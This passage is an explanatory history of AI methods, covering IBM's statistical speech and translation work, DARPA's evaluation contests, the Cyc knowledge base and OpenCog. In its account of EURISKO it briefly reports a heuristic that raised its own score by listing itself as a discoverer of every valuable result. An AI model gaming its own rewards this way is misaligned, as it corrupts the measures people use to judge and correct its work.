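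Strategic Computing was supposed to produce an automated assistant for fighter pilots, battle-management software for the Navy and robot vehicles for the Army (*Computer technology*, Issues in Science and Technology). It ended new spending on AI in 1988, according to Wikipedia's *AI winter*. Roland and Shiman found in *Strategic Computing* (2002) that even the programme's veterans disagreed about its goals and achievements. *ARPA and SCI*, a review of their book, attributes the mixed results to bottlenecks that nobody could have overcome at the time.

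### Recovering words from sound

Frederick Jelinek's speech group at IBM started in 1972, well before the expert-system boom. Many speech researchers at the time tried to write rules for how people pronounce words and form sentences. Jelinek's group instead treated speech recognition as decoding a garbled message, where the goal is to find the sentence that most probably produced a given sound. That depends on how likely a speaker is to say the sentence at all, and on how likely the sentence is to come out as that sound. "Ice cream" and "I scream" sound almost the same, for example, but after "a bowl of" only "ice cream" is likely.

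The group estimated both quantities from data, using recordings for the sounds and counts of word sequences for the sentences. Jelinek is famous for remarking that the recogniser's performance went up every time he fired a linguist, though accounts differ on the wording. In 2004 he gave a talk called "Some of My Best Friends Are Linguists".

### Translation as decoding

In his 1949 memorandum, Warren Weaver also suggested that a translator might treat a foreign text as English written in a strange code. In the late 1980s, Peter Brown, Robert Mercer and other members of the IBM group developed a translation method based on a literal reading of this idea. One reviewer of their first conference submission wrote that "the crude force of computers is not science". They published the method in 1990 and its full mathematics in 1993.

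Suppose *f* is a French sentence and *e* a possible English translation. The program should choose the *e* with the highest P(e|f), the probability of the English given the French. By a standard rule of probability:

P(e|f) = P(e) × P(f|e) / P(f)

The French sentence is the same for every translation the program considers, so P(f) does not affect the choice. The program picks the *e* that maximises P(e)P(f|e).

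P(e) is a language model like the one built from the Berkeley restaurant sentences. P(f|e), the translation model, measures how well the French corresponds to the English. Take the French phrase "avocat mûr". "Mûr" means ripe, and "avocat" means either avocado or lawyer. With made-up numbers, four candidates might score as follows:

| English candidate | P(e), per billion | P(f\|e) | Product, per billion |
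|---|---|---|---|
| ripe avocado | 200 | 0.5 | 100 |
| avocado ripe | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| ripe lawyer | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.06 |
| ripe banana | 500 | 0.0001 | 0.05 |

The translation model gives the lawyer a slightly higher probability and does not distinguish good word order from bad. The language model gives the banana a higher probability, and multiplying the two models' probabilities produces the right answer. Reversing the problem lets the program learn good English from ordinary English text, which is far more plentiful than translated text, and allows the translation model to be fairly crude.

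Bar-Hillel argued that choosing the right sense of "pen" requires knowledge of the sizes of things, but this program chooses the right sense of "avocat", which is French for both "lawyer" and "avocado", without any stored knowledge that fruit ripens and lawyers don't. It would choose the wrong sense in a story where somebody called a lawyer ripe, unless the language model used enough of the story to make that likely.

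To get P(f|e), the IBM group needed to know which English words go with which French ones, and nobody told the program. Here is how their simplest model would learn it from just two pairs of phrases, "the house"/"la maison" and "the flower"/"la fleur":

1. The program starts by dividing each French word equally between the English words opposite it. "The" collects half of "la" from each pair, half of "maison" and half of "fleur", which add up to two words. So "the" becomes "la" with probability 1/2, "maison" with 1/4 and "fleur" with 1/4. "House" becomes "la" or "maison" with probability 1/2 each.
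2. The program now divides the words again, in proportion to these probabilities. "Maison" has a probability of 1/4 under "the" and 1/2 under "house", so a third of it goes to "the" and two-thirds to "house".
3. The program recalculates the probabilities and repeats. After three rounds, "the" becomes "la" with probability 0.69, and "house" becomes "maison" with probability 0.64. Both numbers keep rising towards 1.

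"La" and "the" appear in both pairs, and from this evidence alone the program builds a small dictionary. The 1993 paper describes five increasingly complex models, which take account of word positions and of English words that become several French ones, such as "not", which becomes "ne" and "pas". The group trained them on about 1.8 million sentence pairs from the Canadian parliament's records, which appear in both languages.

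An early version of the program learned from parliamentary records that the French for "hear" is almost always "bravo", because the French record has "Bravo!" where members shout "Hear, hear!" in English. In the 1990 experiment, the program translated 73 French sentences using a vocabulary of 1,000 English words, and 48% of the translations were acceptable. Correcting them took about 60% fewer keystrokes than typing translations from scratch. The result was modest, but it required no hand-written rules of French grammar.

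### The contest format

DARPA had its own reasons to want measurable results. A 1966 report by a committee under John Pierce of Bell Laboratories had ended most American funding for machine translation. Three years later Pierce attacked speech recognition, comparing its appeal to that of schemes for turning water into gasoline. "To sell suckers, one uses deceit and offers glamour," he wrote. DARPA funded a large speech programme in the early 1970s, but support then dried up for about a decade.

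The linguist Mark Liberman credits Charles Wayne, a DARPA programme manager, with restarting the funding in 1986 by centring it on evaluation. Everyone DARPA funded worked on the same well-defined task with the same data, and a neutral body scored their programs on unseen material. A laboratory therefore couldn't win support with a good demonstration on sentences of its own choosing. In speech recognition the score was the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words spoken. If somebody says "book a flight to Boston" and the program outputs "book flight to Austin", it has dropped one of the five words and got another wrong, an error rate of 40%.

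Several laboratories took DARPA's speech tests in 1987. The organisers also distributed a CD-ROM with recordings of 420 speakers, more speech than hardly any laboratory could then have collected itself. In a later task, systems answered spoken questions about flights between American cities, and similar contests followed in extracting facts from news reports and searching documents. *A Snapshot of Two DARPA Speech and Natural Language Programs* (Wayne, 1991) lists "objective performance evaluation" among the programs' main features. Wayne was then working in the DARPA office that had run much of Strategic Computing.

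Such contests suited statistical methods. A team could try a change, measure the error rate overnight and keep the change if the rate fell, whereas XCON's maintainers had to wait for factories to report errors. The training data also came free with the task, and new teams could enter without linguists.

The format did not guarantee that statistical systems would win, though. In the flight tests, one of the best systems, from Carnegie Mellon, used a hand-written grammar. As with XCON, people could write enough rules to cover a narrow subject. When DARPA tested translation programs in the early 1990s, IBM's system produced more fluent English than Systran, a long-established rule-based system, but Systran conveyed the content more accurately.

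At a 1992 workshop, John Prange of the National Security Agency noted that many speech groups were using variations on one statistical method, and that the tests might be drawing effort towards whatever was easy to evaluate. Bar-Hillel had given a related warning in 1960, against judging translation by the share of ambiguities already solved. A word error rate counts every word equally, so a program can improve its score for years on common cases without getting better at sentences that require knowledge of what causes what.

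### Why the method spread

IBM's speech group adopted statistics in the 1970s, and the translation group did so while expert systems were still selling well, so the AI winter alone cannot explain the change. If disappointment with AI's promises played a part, it was mostly the older disappointment with speech and translation that Pierce had described, which led DARPA to insist on tests.

Publication records give more support to the idea that funders played a role. In 2012 Ashton Anderson, Dan McFarland and Dan Jurafsky used software to sort the main computational linguistics society's papers from 1980 to 2008 by topic, and tracked how authors moved between topics. They found that the government-sponsored contests of 1989 to 1994 brought new researchers into the field and linked its early topics to the later probabilistic ones. We would expect this if the contests spread the speech laboratories'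 methods. The study can't show what would have happened without the contests, since there was no comparable field that lacked them.

In a 2018 study of AI as a whole, Dominique Cardon, Jean-Philippe Cointet and Antoine Mazières mapped which authors other researchers cite together, and found that connectionists and symbolic researchers formed largely separate communities. Symbolic work had more influence from about the mid-1960s to the early 1990s, and connectionist work later overtook it. Cardon and his colleagues describe the rivalry as a dispute over what the designer should put into the machine. Symbolic researchers supplied the rules and let the machine work out the answers, while connectionists supplied examples with answers and let the machine find the rules. The map fits language research only loosely, because IBM's translation models contained no neural networks, and most language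 researchers who used statistics ignored neural networks for much of the 1990s and 2000s.

The new methods probably lasted mainly because of results and data. In 2001 Michele Banko and Eric Brill of Microsoft trained four learning methods to choose between easily confused words, such as "then" and "than", on up to a billion words of text. All four were still improving at that size, and the choice of method mattered less than the amount of text. By contrast, XCON's developers had to discover most of its special cases from its mistakes and write rules for them by hand. More text covers rare cases without anyone having to think of them, and both text and computing became much cheaper through the 1990s.

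Language programs still relied on human knowledge after the turn to statistics. The best statistical parsers of the 1990s, which worked out the grammatical structure of sentences, learned from the Penn Treebank, a collection of several million words that people had labelled by hand. Linguists had recorded their judgements as examples, where contradictions and exceptions did much less damage than in a set of rules. Statistical methods prevailed in language research partly because they tolerated inconsistencies in human knowledge better than rules did, and because a project could pay for labels once rather than keep paying to maintain rules.

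### From counts to neural networks

Shared tests also helped bring neural networks back. In 2012 a University of Toronto network had an error rate of about 15% in an annual contest to recognise objects in photographs, against 26% for the next best entry. Language researchers adopted neural networks over the next few years. By 2014 networks could translate without a separate language model or an explicit list of matching words, and in 2016 Google began switching its translation service to them. The service had started with Systran's rules and moved to IBM-style statistics about a decade earlier.

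Language models, which had supplied only the P(e) term of the formula, later became able to translate on their own. Starting around 2018, researchers trained very large networks just to predict words in general text, and found that the networks learned other abilities too. The web contains French sentences followed by their English versions, so a program that predicts the next word well enough will produce a translation when given a French sentence followed by "in English:". GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, could do this after seeing a few examples in its input, though it wasn't trained specifically to translate.

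## How did Cyc work, and why did it miss its goal?

Bar-Hillel thought it impossible to give a machine the universal encyclopedia that it would need to understand ordinary sentences. The largest attempt to do so is Cyc, whose name comes from "encyclopedia". Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford University, started it in 1984, and his team entered common-sense knowledge by hand for the next four decades. Lenat planned to enter only enough for the program to learn the rest by reading, but Cyc missed that goal.

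### Two programs that ran out of ideas

Lenat came to his plan through two programs that made discoveries for a while and then stopped. The first, AM (Automated Mathematician), was his doctoral project of 1976. It began with 115 concepts from set theory and about 250 heuristics, or rules of thumb about what is worth investigating. One heuristic was that if a function is interesting, so are the inputs that give extreme results. Applying this to the function that lists a number's divisors singles out numbers with very few divisors, and those with exactly two are the prime numbers. Lenat reported that AM also arrived at Goldbach's conjecture, which states that every even number above two is the sum of two primes.

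After that, AM produced mostly trivia. It could invent concepts but not heuristics, and it made progress again only when Lenat added some. His next program, EURISKO, could revise its own heuristics. In 1981 Lenat used it to design a fleet for a tournament in the space-battle game Traveller. Its 96 ships, most slow and heavily armoured, beat opponents who typically had about 20 large ones. Lenat gave himself 60% of the credit and EURISKO 40%, since he had gone through its new heuristics every morning and deleted the bad ones. One heuristic had earned nearly the highest possible score by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever the program found something valuable. Like AM, EURISKO eventually stopped making progress.

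Lenat concluded that both programs had been using up knowledge that he had built into them. He thought people don't run out because they can draw analogies from a huge stock of everyday knowledge, as a doctor might in thinking of an infection as an enemy to encircle. Lenat (1995) wrote in *CYC* that "learning occurs at the fringe of what one already knows", so a program that starts with almost no knowledge will learn very little.

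The evidence for this was weaker than it looked. Graeme Ritchie and Keith Hanna argued in 1984 that Lenat had described AM too vaguely for anyone to rebuild it, and that it was probably more complicated than he claimed. He hadn't published the code, so other researchers could not find out which parts of AM produced its results. Lenat conceded that he should have provided the code, but he never did.

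### Priming the pump

Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd extended the diagnosis to the rest of AI in *CYC* (1985), the project's founding article. Expert systems broke down on problems their builders had not foreseen, and programs that learned or processed language did not scale up. Lenat and colleagues attributed these failures to the lack of a large base of knowledge about the real world. Lenat liked to tell of a medical program that diagnosed his rusty car with measles because he had told it about the reddish spots. *Common Sense Reasoning*, a 2006 paper on Cyc, lists the sort of rule such a program lacks, including "Inanimate objects don't get diseases".

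Lenat compared his plan to priming a pump. His team would encode knowledge by hand until the program had enough to make some sense of English text. It would then read, with people correcting its mistakes, and each thing it learned would make further reading easier. Once it had caught up with what people had written, it would run experiments of its own. Stanford could not have paid for such a project, but MCC could, so Lenat moved to its headquarters in Austin, Texas. MCC was a research consortium that American companies had founded out of fear of Japan.

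The team first planned to encode encyclopedia articles. A typical article was one paragraph long and took about a day to encode, so 30,000 articles would take around 150 person-years, or less than eight years for a staff of 20. But encyclopedias leave out what every reader already knows, which was the knowledge Lenat wanted. Within five years the team had turned to encoding this unstated knowledge, which Lenat called the white space in a text.

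He often illustrated this with two sentences: "Napoleon died in 1821. Wellington was greatly saddened." Readers infer that Wellington was alive in 1821, that he heard the news, and that the news then made him sad, though the text states none of this. They may also know that the two men were enemies, and that a general can mourn an enemy he respects. Lenat told the journalist Clive Thompson in 2001 that the team had started by covering perhaps 150 feet of wall with notes and arrows to work out what knowledge these sentences require. Much of that knowledge is too obvious for anyone to write down. *Toward a New Science of Common Sense* (2021) gives the example "if someone dies, they stay dead".

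To find more of this knowledge, Cyc's staff read random texts and looked for places where the writer relied on the reader's existing knowledge. *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023) gives the example "The horse was led into the barn while its head was still wet". If we replace "head" with "roof", "its" refers to the barn instead of the horse. So Cyc needs the facts that horses have heads and barns have roofs. The staff then generalised each fact as far as they could. "Horses have heads" became "animals have heads", and "different horses don't share a leg" became a rule that different physical objects don't share parts.

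Bar-Hillel had pointed out that people could not have stored the endless facts about eight chairs. Lenat's answer was to store general knowledge from which a program could infer such facts. For the 10,000 most common kinds of living things, a program would need about 100 million separate statements such as "no moose is a mouse". Cyc's staff instead gave it the biologists' classification of species and a rule to assume that two groups have no members in common if neither is part of the other.

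### Statements, exceptions and contexts

Cyc stores its knowledge in a formal language called CycL. A few statements, slightly simplified, look like this:

| CycL | Meaning |
|---|---|
| (isa Pingu Penguin) | Pingu is a penguin. |
| (genls Penguin Bird) | Every penguin is a bird. |
| (implies (isa ?X Bird) (canFly ?X)) | If something is a bird, it can fly. |

In ordinary logic these statements would prove that Pingu can fly, and adding that penguins cannot fly would produce a contradiction. CycL avoids this with default truth values. A statement can be true or false without exception, true or false by default, or undecided. "Birds can fly" is true by default, so the engine uses it until it finds a better reason to conclude the opposite, such as a rule about penguins.

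The engine therefore collects arguments for and against each answer instead of looking for a single proof. Lenat and Marcus ask us to suppose that most Spaniards speak Spanish at home, that most people in the city of Vitoria speak Basque, and that a Spaniard called Fred lives there. One argument is that Fred speaks Spanish at home because he is a Spaniard, and the other is that he speaks Basque because he lives in Vitoria. Cyc ranks the second argument higher because it is more specific.

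Early versions of Cyc attached a number to each statement to show how certain it was. The team dropped the numbers because nobody knew the true values. Lenat explained in 1995 that dozens of people would have been inventing figures for hundreds of thousands of rules, and adjusting the fourth or fifth decimal place to make one rule override another. In the final scheme, people could record that one statement was less likely than another, but they entered probabilities only where statistics existed.

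Another problem is that an event can have any number of details. We could record that John gave Mary a book as (gave John Mary Book1), but this leaves no room to add that it happened in August, in a library, or as a birthday present. Cyc follows the philosopher Donald Davidson and treats the event as an object. One statement creates Event123, and further statements record that its giver was John, its receiver Mary and its date some day in August. People can add more details without changing the earlier statements.

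Most common-sense statements also depend on circumstances. We can usually see people's noses but not their hearts, but we can't see noses in the dark, and we can see a heart during heart surgery. Cyc groups its statements into contexts, also called microtheories, each with its own assumptions. In the Star Wars context Cyc can name several Jedi, but in the real-world context it answers that there are none. By 2023 it had about 10,000 named contexts for periods, places, activities and people's beliefs.

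Contexts also let Cyc reason about suppositions. To test whether every Canadian province is part of Canada, it creates a temporary context, adds an imaginary province and checks whether the conclusion holds for it. This resembles the counterfactual level of Pearl's hierarchy. Deciding which real-world facts still hold in the imagined situation is difficult and requires more hand-written rules. Lenat wrote that the team handled causality, time and space with many small theories, each covering some of the common cases, rather than looking for one general solution.

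### A parent and a first step

Lenat and Marcus give an example of how Cyc reasons. A person sees their daughter take her first step, and the question is whether the person is smiling. The description in logic has a person *p*, the daughter *d* and an event *e*, in which *d* walks and which *p* sees, and it adds that *d* has never walked before. The engine may use six rules:

1. People love their children.
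2. Learning that a loved one has accomplished something significant makes you happy.
3. When something makes you happy, you smile.
4. Taking one's first step is a significant accomplishment.
5. If you see an event, you know who is doing what.
6. A person's daughter is one of their children.

The engine starts by assuming the opposite of what it wants to show, namely that *p* is not smiling. It then combines statements until it reaches a contradiction:

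- From rules 6 and 1, people love their daughters, so *p* loves *d*.
- From rule 4, *d* has accomplished something significant.
- From rule 5, *p* knows that *d* is walking, and so finds out about the accomplishment.
- From rule 2, *p* is happy.
- From rule 3, *p* is smiling, which contradicts the assumption.

The engine rejects the assumption and answers that *p* is smiling. Its steps, translated into stiff but readable English, show how it reached that answer. The engine doesn't need any text about this family, and anyone who doubts the answer can see which rule to dispute.

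It is easy to leave something out, even in an example this short. Rule 4 applies to people, and *p* is described as a person but *d* is not, so a complete version also needs the fact that a person's daughter is a person.

Each of these rules also has exceptions. Lenat and Marcus acknowledge that a long chain of steps that are usually true can lead to a false conclusion, and they report that Cyc often produces arguments a hundred steps long. If each step were 99% reliable and the steps were independent, such an argument would be right about 37% of the time. Many steps are more reliable than that (a daughter is always a child, for example), but without probabilities the engine cannot calculate the total risk of error. *U.S. News & World Report* wrote in 2003 that Cyc, asked how terrorists might attack the Hoover Dam, had once proposed 1,000 trained dolphins carrying explosives. Cyc's rules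 did not exclude this plan, though a person would reject it as absurdly unlikely.

As with the rules about rain and wet streets, logic doesn't distinguish between rules 2 and 3, which describe causes, and rule 6, which is about the meaning of a word. In strict logic, rule 3 also implies that a parent who can't smile because the dentist has numbed their mouth is not happy, so Cyc would need an exception for this case.

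### Turning off the general prover

Wolfram (2023), in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, recalls that Lenat first thought the main problem was searching for correct inferences. Lenat had made this problem harder by insisting on a rich language. Cyc first stored each concept with a list of properties, as on a filing card, but this format could not express sentences like "Israel believes the U.S. wanted Arafat to receive the Nobel Peace Prize". By the late 1980s Cyc's language, CycL, had become a logic that allows statements about other statements. No known general method makes inference fast in such a logic.

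The size of the knowledge base adds to the difficulty. *Controlling Search in Very large Commonsense Knowledge Bases* (2016) reports that Cyc contained 365,593 concepts, almost a million statements that one concept falls under another, and about 99,000 rules that chain two relations together. XCON, by contrast, had about three ways to continue at each step. According to Lenat and Marcus, a single step of reasoning from everything in Cyc could produce tens of billions of conclusions, nearly all of them irrelevant to any given question.

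To speed up reasoning, the team stored each statement in more than one form. People read and write CycL, and Cyc translates it into internal forms that suit particular kinds of problem. Each form has its own module, a small program that does one kind of reasoning fast. For example, to find out whether Austin is in the Milky Way, a general method would have to go from Austin to Texas, from Texas to the United States and so on. One module works out all such chains in advance and looks up the answer. Other modules solve quadratic equations or balance chemical ones.

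The modules share a blackboard, a common workspace where each posts its results. The module that can make progress most efficiently does so, and then all of them try again on the simpler problem that remains, until they find an answer or time runs out. There were 20 modules in 1989 and over 1,100 thirty years later. The team was building the inference engine by hand too, one special case at a time. When Cyc reached the right answer too slowly, the staff showed its reasoning to a human expert, asked how the expert avoided all those steps, and often wrote a new module from the reply.

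As a last resort, the modules could call a general theorem prover, which could in principle handle any problem. In a footnote to the 2023 paper, Lenat wrote that over decades, more than a million queries in a row had reached the prover and timed out. About ten years earlier, the team had "quietly turned the general theorem prover off", and the only effect was that Cyc sometimes ran a bit faster. Cyc can therefore fail to find an answer that follows from its own statements. Lenat had already accepted this limitation in 1995 in exchange for a rich language and reasonable speed.

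### Forecasts and results

In *CYC*, the project's midterm report, Lenat and Guha (1990) argued that the project might be complete in five years. They expected the program to be ready by then to learn mainly by reading. Lenat made several more forecasts of this kind.

| Year | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 30,000 encyclopedia articles encoded by 1993 | The team dropped the encyclopedia plan. |
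| 1990 | Ready to learn by reading in 1995 | In 1995 the system had about a million hand-written statements, and Lenat put large-scale learning in the next ten years. |
| 1995 | Great progress in reading and learning by 2005 | In 2006 Cyc's translations from English were right about half the time. |
| 2001 | 100 million statements by 2007 | In 2017 there were about 15 million. |

The forecast for 2007 relied on volunteers. Cyc had about 1.5 million statements in 2001, and Lenat expected internet users to add millions more within a year. He thought Cyc would have as much knowledge as a typical person once it reached 100 million. Cycorp, the company that took over the project, later released an online game in which players judged whether statements were true, but contributions fell far short of what Lenat had hoped for.

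Lenat called the number of statements a "red herring", because a good general rule can replace a million particular ones. In a 2017 column for Cognitive World, he contrasted Cyc's 15 million items with the 70 billion facts behind Google's search engine, and explained that most of Cyc's were general, such as "If you own something, you own all its parts". This is a fair point about the comparison with Google, but Lenat himself had made the forecast of 100 million.

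By the early 2020s Cyc had around 30 million statements, which had taken about 2,000 person-years and $200 million. If a person-year is 2,000 working hours, that is about eight minutes per statement, far below Lenat's early estimate of 80 minutes, perhaps partly because later statements were simpler. Even at that rate, a team of 50 would need over 90 years to write the missing 70 million. Hiring more people was not an easy solution, because larger teams generally produced less in total when Cycorp tried them, so the plan could only work if the program took over the writing.

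### What customers used it for

Long-term funding promised by MCC carried Cyc through the AI winter, when many makers of expert systems went out of business. In 1994 the project split off as Cycorp, which Stanford Magazine described in 2002 as supported by contracts with government agencies and private companies. Lenat said in 2005 that the company was profitable and had no debt, and that about half its revenue came from the government. At a 2018 meeting of expert-system pioneers, he described Cycorp as the last large expert-system company still in business.

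Most of Cycorp's contracts have left little public trace, but two are well documented. From 2004 to 2008 Cycorp ran the Terrorism Knowledge Base for the American government, which held over 200,000 statements about more than 2,000 people, 700 groups and 6,500 attacks. Intelligence specialists with a little training could enter up to 100 statements an hour by filling in forms. From 2007 the Cleveland Clinic used Cyc to find patients for medical studies. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 years worth of knowledge finally goes to work* (2016) gives a sample request, "Find patients with bacteria after a pericardial window", and reports that the system was also meant to explain why it chose each patient.

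Neither system read English on its own. A doctor typed a phrase, Cyc displayed fragments of CycL that might match it, and the doctor clicked on the right ones. Cyc then assembled them into a query and searched the clinic's records.

Lenat used the clinic to argue that encoding common sense had been worthwhile. In a 2019 talk he said that the project had required 120,000 new statements, about 0.5% of the knowledge base, and that 95% of the statements Cyc used to answer the doctors' questions were already there. This is the best evidence he offered that knowledge entered for one purpose can serve another. But the 95% is hard to interpret, because it would include very general statements, such as those that place one category inside another or one date before another. A programmer could add many of these to a system built for hospitals with little work. We also can't tell from the figure how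 many questions such a system would have got wrong.

Another project with the clinic fits the argument about causes more closely. Researchers had databases of patients' genes and diseases, but the statistical links between mutations and diseases were very noisy. According to Lenat and Marcus, Cyc looked for a chain of causes that could explain each link. For example, a mutation might lie next to a gene whose protein might affect a chemical reaction that, several steps later, disturbed bone turnover and led to early osteoporosis. Such a chain usually implies other effects, such as slightly raised vitamin D, which the researchers could check for in the same records. This is a sensible use of a symbolic causal model because it gives a reason to believe some correlations and doubt others. Lenat and Marcus don't report how many links this method confirmed.

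Cyc entered at least one open comparison with rivals. In 2003 the Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen paid for the first stage of Project Halo, which aimed at a program that could tutor students in science. Teams from Cycorp, the research institute SRI International and the German company Ontoprise each encoded about 70 pages of an advanced high-school chemistry syllabus. Their programs then had to answer new exam questions and explain the answers. Noah Friedland and colleagues reported in 2004 that all three performed about as well as the median human candidate. That was an impressive result for symbolic AI, but Cyc's rivals achieved it without a common-sense knowledge base nearly as large, perhaps because a chemistry exam doesn't need much common sense.

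### Why the pump never ran

The machine-learning researcher Pedro Domingos called Cyc "the most notorious failure in the history of AI" in a 2015 book. Ernest Davis, a longtime researcher of common-sense reasoning, thought this harsh, but wrote in 2016 that most AI researchers, even most specialists in symbolic knowledge, regarded Cyc as an elaborate failure. Researchers have offered several explanations, some stronger than others.

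The most important reason Cyc missed its goal is that it never learned to read well. In 1994 Lenat and Guha estimated that its grammar module could analyse about 75% of the sentences in a typical issue of *USA Today*. But the program also had to turn each sentence into the right CycL statement, and in the tests that *Common Sense Reasoning* describes, it did so about half the time. People had to check every statement because the engine reasons from false statements as readily as from true ones, and in 2023 they were still checking each new one by hand.

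Lenat knew that a program needs knowledge to read and gains knowledge by reading. He hoped that with a large enough stock of knowledge, Cyc could learn more by reading, but nobody could say in advance how large it had to be. A million statements were not enough, nor were 30 million. Cyc may have needed still more, but more likely common sense was not the main thing missing, since programs with no hand-written common sense later became far better at English than Cyc.

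Those programs are also evidence against the lesson that Lenat drew from AM and EURISKO. In 1995 he wrote that statistics could not determine which kind of pen a box is in, or whether the police or the demonstrators feared violence. This was true of the statistical programs of the time, but not of large language models. In 2023 Lenat and Marcus still argued that a program trained on text might never learn that people believe cats can breathe, because nobody bothers to write it. ChatGPT had given a wrong answer when they asked whether Vladimir Putin believes it. Newer models answer questions like this easily, so the knowledge must be in the text at least indirectly. Lenat and Marcus also proposed joining Cyc to language models, partly so that the models could translate English into CycL.

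The work of entering knowledge by hand was a real obstacle, but it resulted from Cyc's failure to learn by reading, since hand entry was only supposed to start the process. Slow inference explains less of why Cyc missed its goal. It forced the team to write over a thousand modules and made every new field take more work, but Cyc answered its customers' questions quickly enough to keep them. Some former employees have claimed in online discussions that much of this customer work relied on algorithms that programmers wrote for each customer, and that Lenat overestimated how much Cyc derived from general principles, though outsiders cannot check these claims.

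Secrecy kept other people from helping with Cyc or finding out what worked, though it was not the reason Cyc failed to learn to read. Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus complained in a 2015 survey of common-sense reasoning that Cycorp had published no systematic evaluation of Cyc's contents, abilities or limits. Some organisations had tested it without publishing the results. Davis and Marcus judged that too little was public for an outsider to say what Cyc had achieved. The 2023 paper, which Marcus wrote with Lenat, gives much more detail on how Cyc works but still no test scores.

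Cycorp let others use parts of the system for a time. OpenCyc, a free version, came out in 2002 with about 6,000 concepts. By 2012 it had 239,000 concepts and two million facts, but most of the facts only placed things in categories. Cycorp withdrew it in 2017, saying that people were confusing the fragment with Cyc itself. ResearchCyc, a fuller version for academics, disappeared a couple of years later. Researchers who worked with ResearchCyc in 2010 reported that even a trained specialist could take several minutes to choose the right context for one statement.

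The fullest history of the project, Yuxi Liu's *Cyc* (2025), is openly hostile to it, though much of it draws on Lenat's own articles and talks. Liu found no result for Cyc on any public benchmark. The most surprising omission is a score on the Winograd Schema Challenge, which uses the kind of sentence pair that Lenat had cited for years to argue that machines need common sense. A good score in the early 2010s, when other programs did little better than chance, would have been Cyc's best advertisement. Cycorp may have had other priorities, but it would very likely have publicized a good score.

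In 1995 Lenat asked whether Cyc was necessary, or whether users would get just as far with a simpler system that lacked common sense. "Nobody knows; the question will be settled empirically," he wrote. Cycorp could have given the same task to Cyc with and without its common-sense statements and published both results. Apparently it never did, so we can't tell whether even the successful applications needed Cyc's 30 million statements or only a good expert system.

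### Cycorp after Lenat

Lenat died in August 2023. *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI* (2025) describes the Cyc initiative as continuing, and Cycorp still sells its technology. When Liu wrote to ask who was running the company, how large the knowledge base was and whether anyone had tested it on public benchmarks, nobody replied.

*A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI* also argues that the lack of a large common-sense knowledge base still holds back practical applications, such as robots that plan household tasks. It proposes an open collection of knowledge modules that other people can inspect and use, which Cyc never became.

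## What became of OpenCog?

OpenCog is a free software framework for building artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can handle as wide a range of problems as a person can. Its developers published the code in January 2008, more than ten years after the AI winter ended. Like Cyc, OpenCog stores knowledge as explicit symbols, but its developers wanted it to learn most of what it knew instead of having people type in the world's common-sense knowledge. They combined logic with statistics and evolutionary search from the beginning.

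The mathematician Ben Goertzel led the project. Goertzel, Bogdanov and colleagues (2023) recount in *OpenCog Hyperon* that the academic AI of the late 1970s and early 1980s put him off, because entering by hand everything a human-like mind needs to know "seemed absurd". When he started programming, he found it very hard to get a self-organising program to achieve anything, and he understood why other researchers entered the knowledge by hand.

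Goertzel's first large system, Webmind, dates from the late 1990s. It consisted of many small programs, called agents, that were meant to run on computers across the internet and look for patterns in the world and in one another. The technology of the time could not support it, and the company behind Webmind closed in 2001. Goertzel and several colleagues then built the Novamente Cognition Engine. Whereas each Webmind agent had done a little of every kind of thinking, Novamente had separate processes for logic, learning and so on that took turns working on one shared store of knowledge, which suited ordinary computers better. Novamente had limited practical use in language processing and signal analysis.

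In 2008 the developers released much of Novamente as OpenCog. One of them, under the username ferrouswheel, presented it in *Project details for OpenCog* (2009) as a common platform where researchers could build and share AI programs.

### The Atomspace and the programs that use it

OpenCog keeps its knowledge in the Atomspace, a network of nodes and links. In an ordinary network a link joins two nodes, so "Pip is hungry" could be a link from a node for Pip to a node for hunger. Adding that Olga believes this is awkward, because the new link would have to end at the first link instead of at a node. The Atomspace makes this simple by letting links point to other links. Cyc's team had changed its language in the 1980s for a similar reason, to express statements about other statements. Nodes and links can also carry numbers, such as an estimate of how likely a statement is to be true.

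Several programs read the Atomspace and write their results back to it. The pattern matcher, which Linas Vepstas developed, takes a statement with blanks, such as "x is a robot", and finds everything that fits. MOSES searches for short programs that solve a given task. It generates many variants, scores them and builds the next generation from the best. It also simplifies each variant to avoid spending time on programs that do the same thing in different ways.

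A large knowledge base allows far too many irrelevant inferences, a problem that led Cyc's staff to write over a thousand special modules. OpenCog addressed this with an attention system that gives each node and link an importance score. An item's score rises when the item proves useful, and some of the score spreads to its neighbours. The other programs concentrate on the items with the highest scores.

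Goertzel expected these programs to help one another, an idea he called cognitive synergy. For instance, if the logic program couldn't prove something, MOSES might find a rule in the data that filled the gap.

### A deduction with probabilities

OpenCog's logic program, Probabilistic Logic Networks (PLN), gives a statement a strength, which is the estimated probability, and a confidence, which reflects the amount of evidence. "Birds can fly" has the same strength whether the evidence is nine fliers among ten birds or 900 among 1,000, but its confidence is higher in the second case.

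Suppose a wildlife park has 1,000 animals, and 100 of them live in a walk-through enclosure. Of those 100, 80% are birds. In the park as a whole, 20% of the animals are birds, 90% of the birds can fly, and 30% of all animals can fly, including bats and insects. What share of the animals in the enclosure can fly?

- Birds that can fly should make up 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 of the enclosure.
- Across the park, birds that can fly make up 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 of the animals. That leaves 0.30 − 0.18 = 0.12 for other fliers. Animals other than birds are 0.8 of the park, so 0.12 / 0.8 = 15% of them can fly.
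- These other animals are 20% of the enclosure, so their fliers add 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.03.
- The total is 0.75.

If A stands for living in the enclosure, B for being a bird, C for being able to fly and s for strength, the general formula is:

s(AC) = s(AB) × s(BC) + (1 − s(AB)) × (s(C) − s(B) × s(BC)) / (1 − s(B))

The formula assumes that birds in the enclosure are as likely to be able to fly as birds elsewhere, and likewise for the other animals. This could be badly wrong. The park has 20 birds that cannot fly. If all of them are in the enclosure, as few as 60% of the animals there might be able to fly, and if none are, as many as 100% might. *PLN and NARS Often Yield Similar strength × confidence* (2024) describes an alternative formula with a different assumption, and concedes that both assumptions are crude and that the one above is arguably cruder.

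PLN can also reason in the other direction. Given only that 40% of the park's birds live in the enclosure, it can use Bayes' rule to calculate the share of the enclosure's animals that are birds, which is 0.4 × 0.2 / 0.1 = 0.8. It then continues as before. PLN's designers call this induction.

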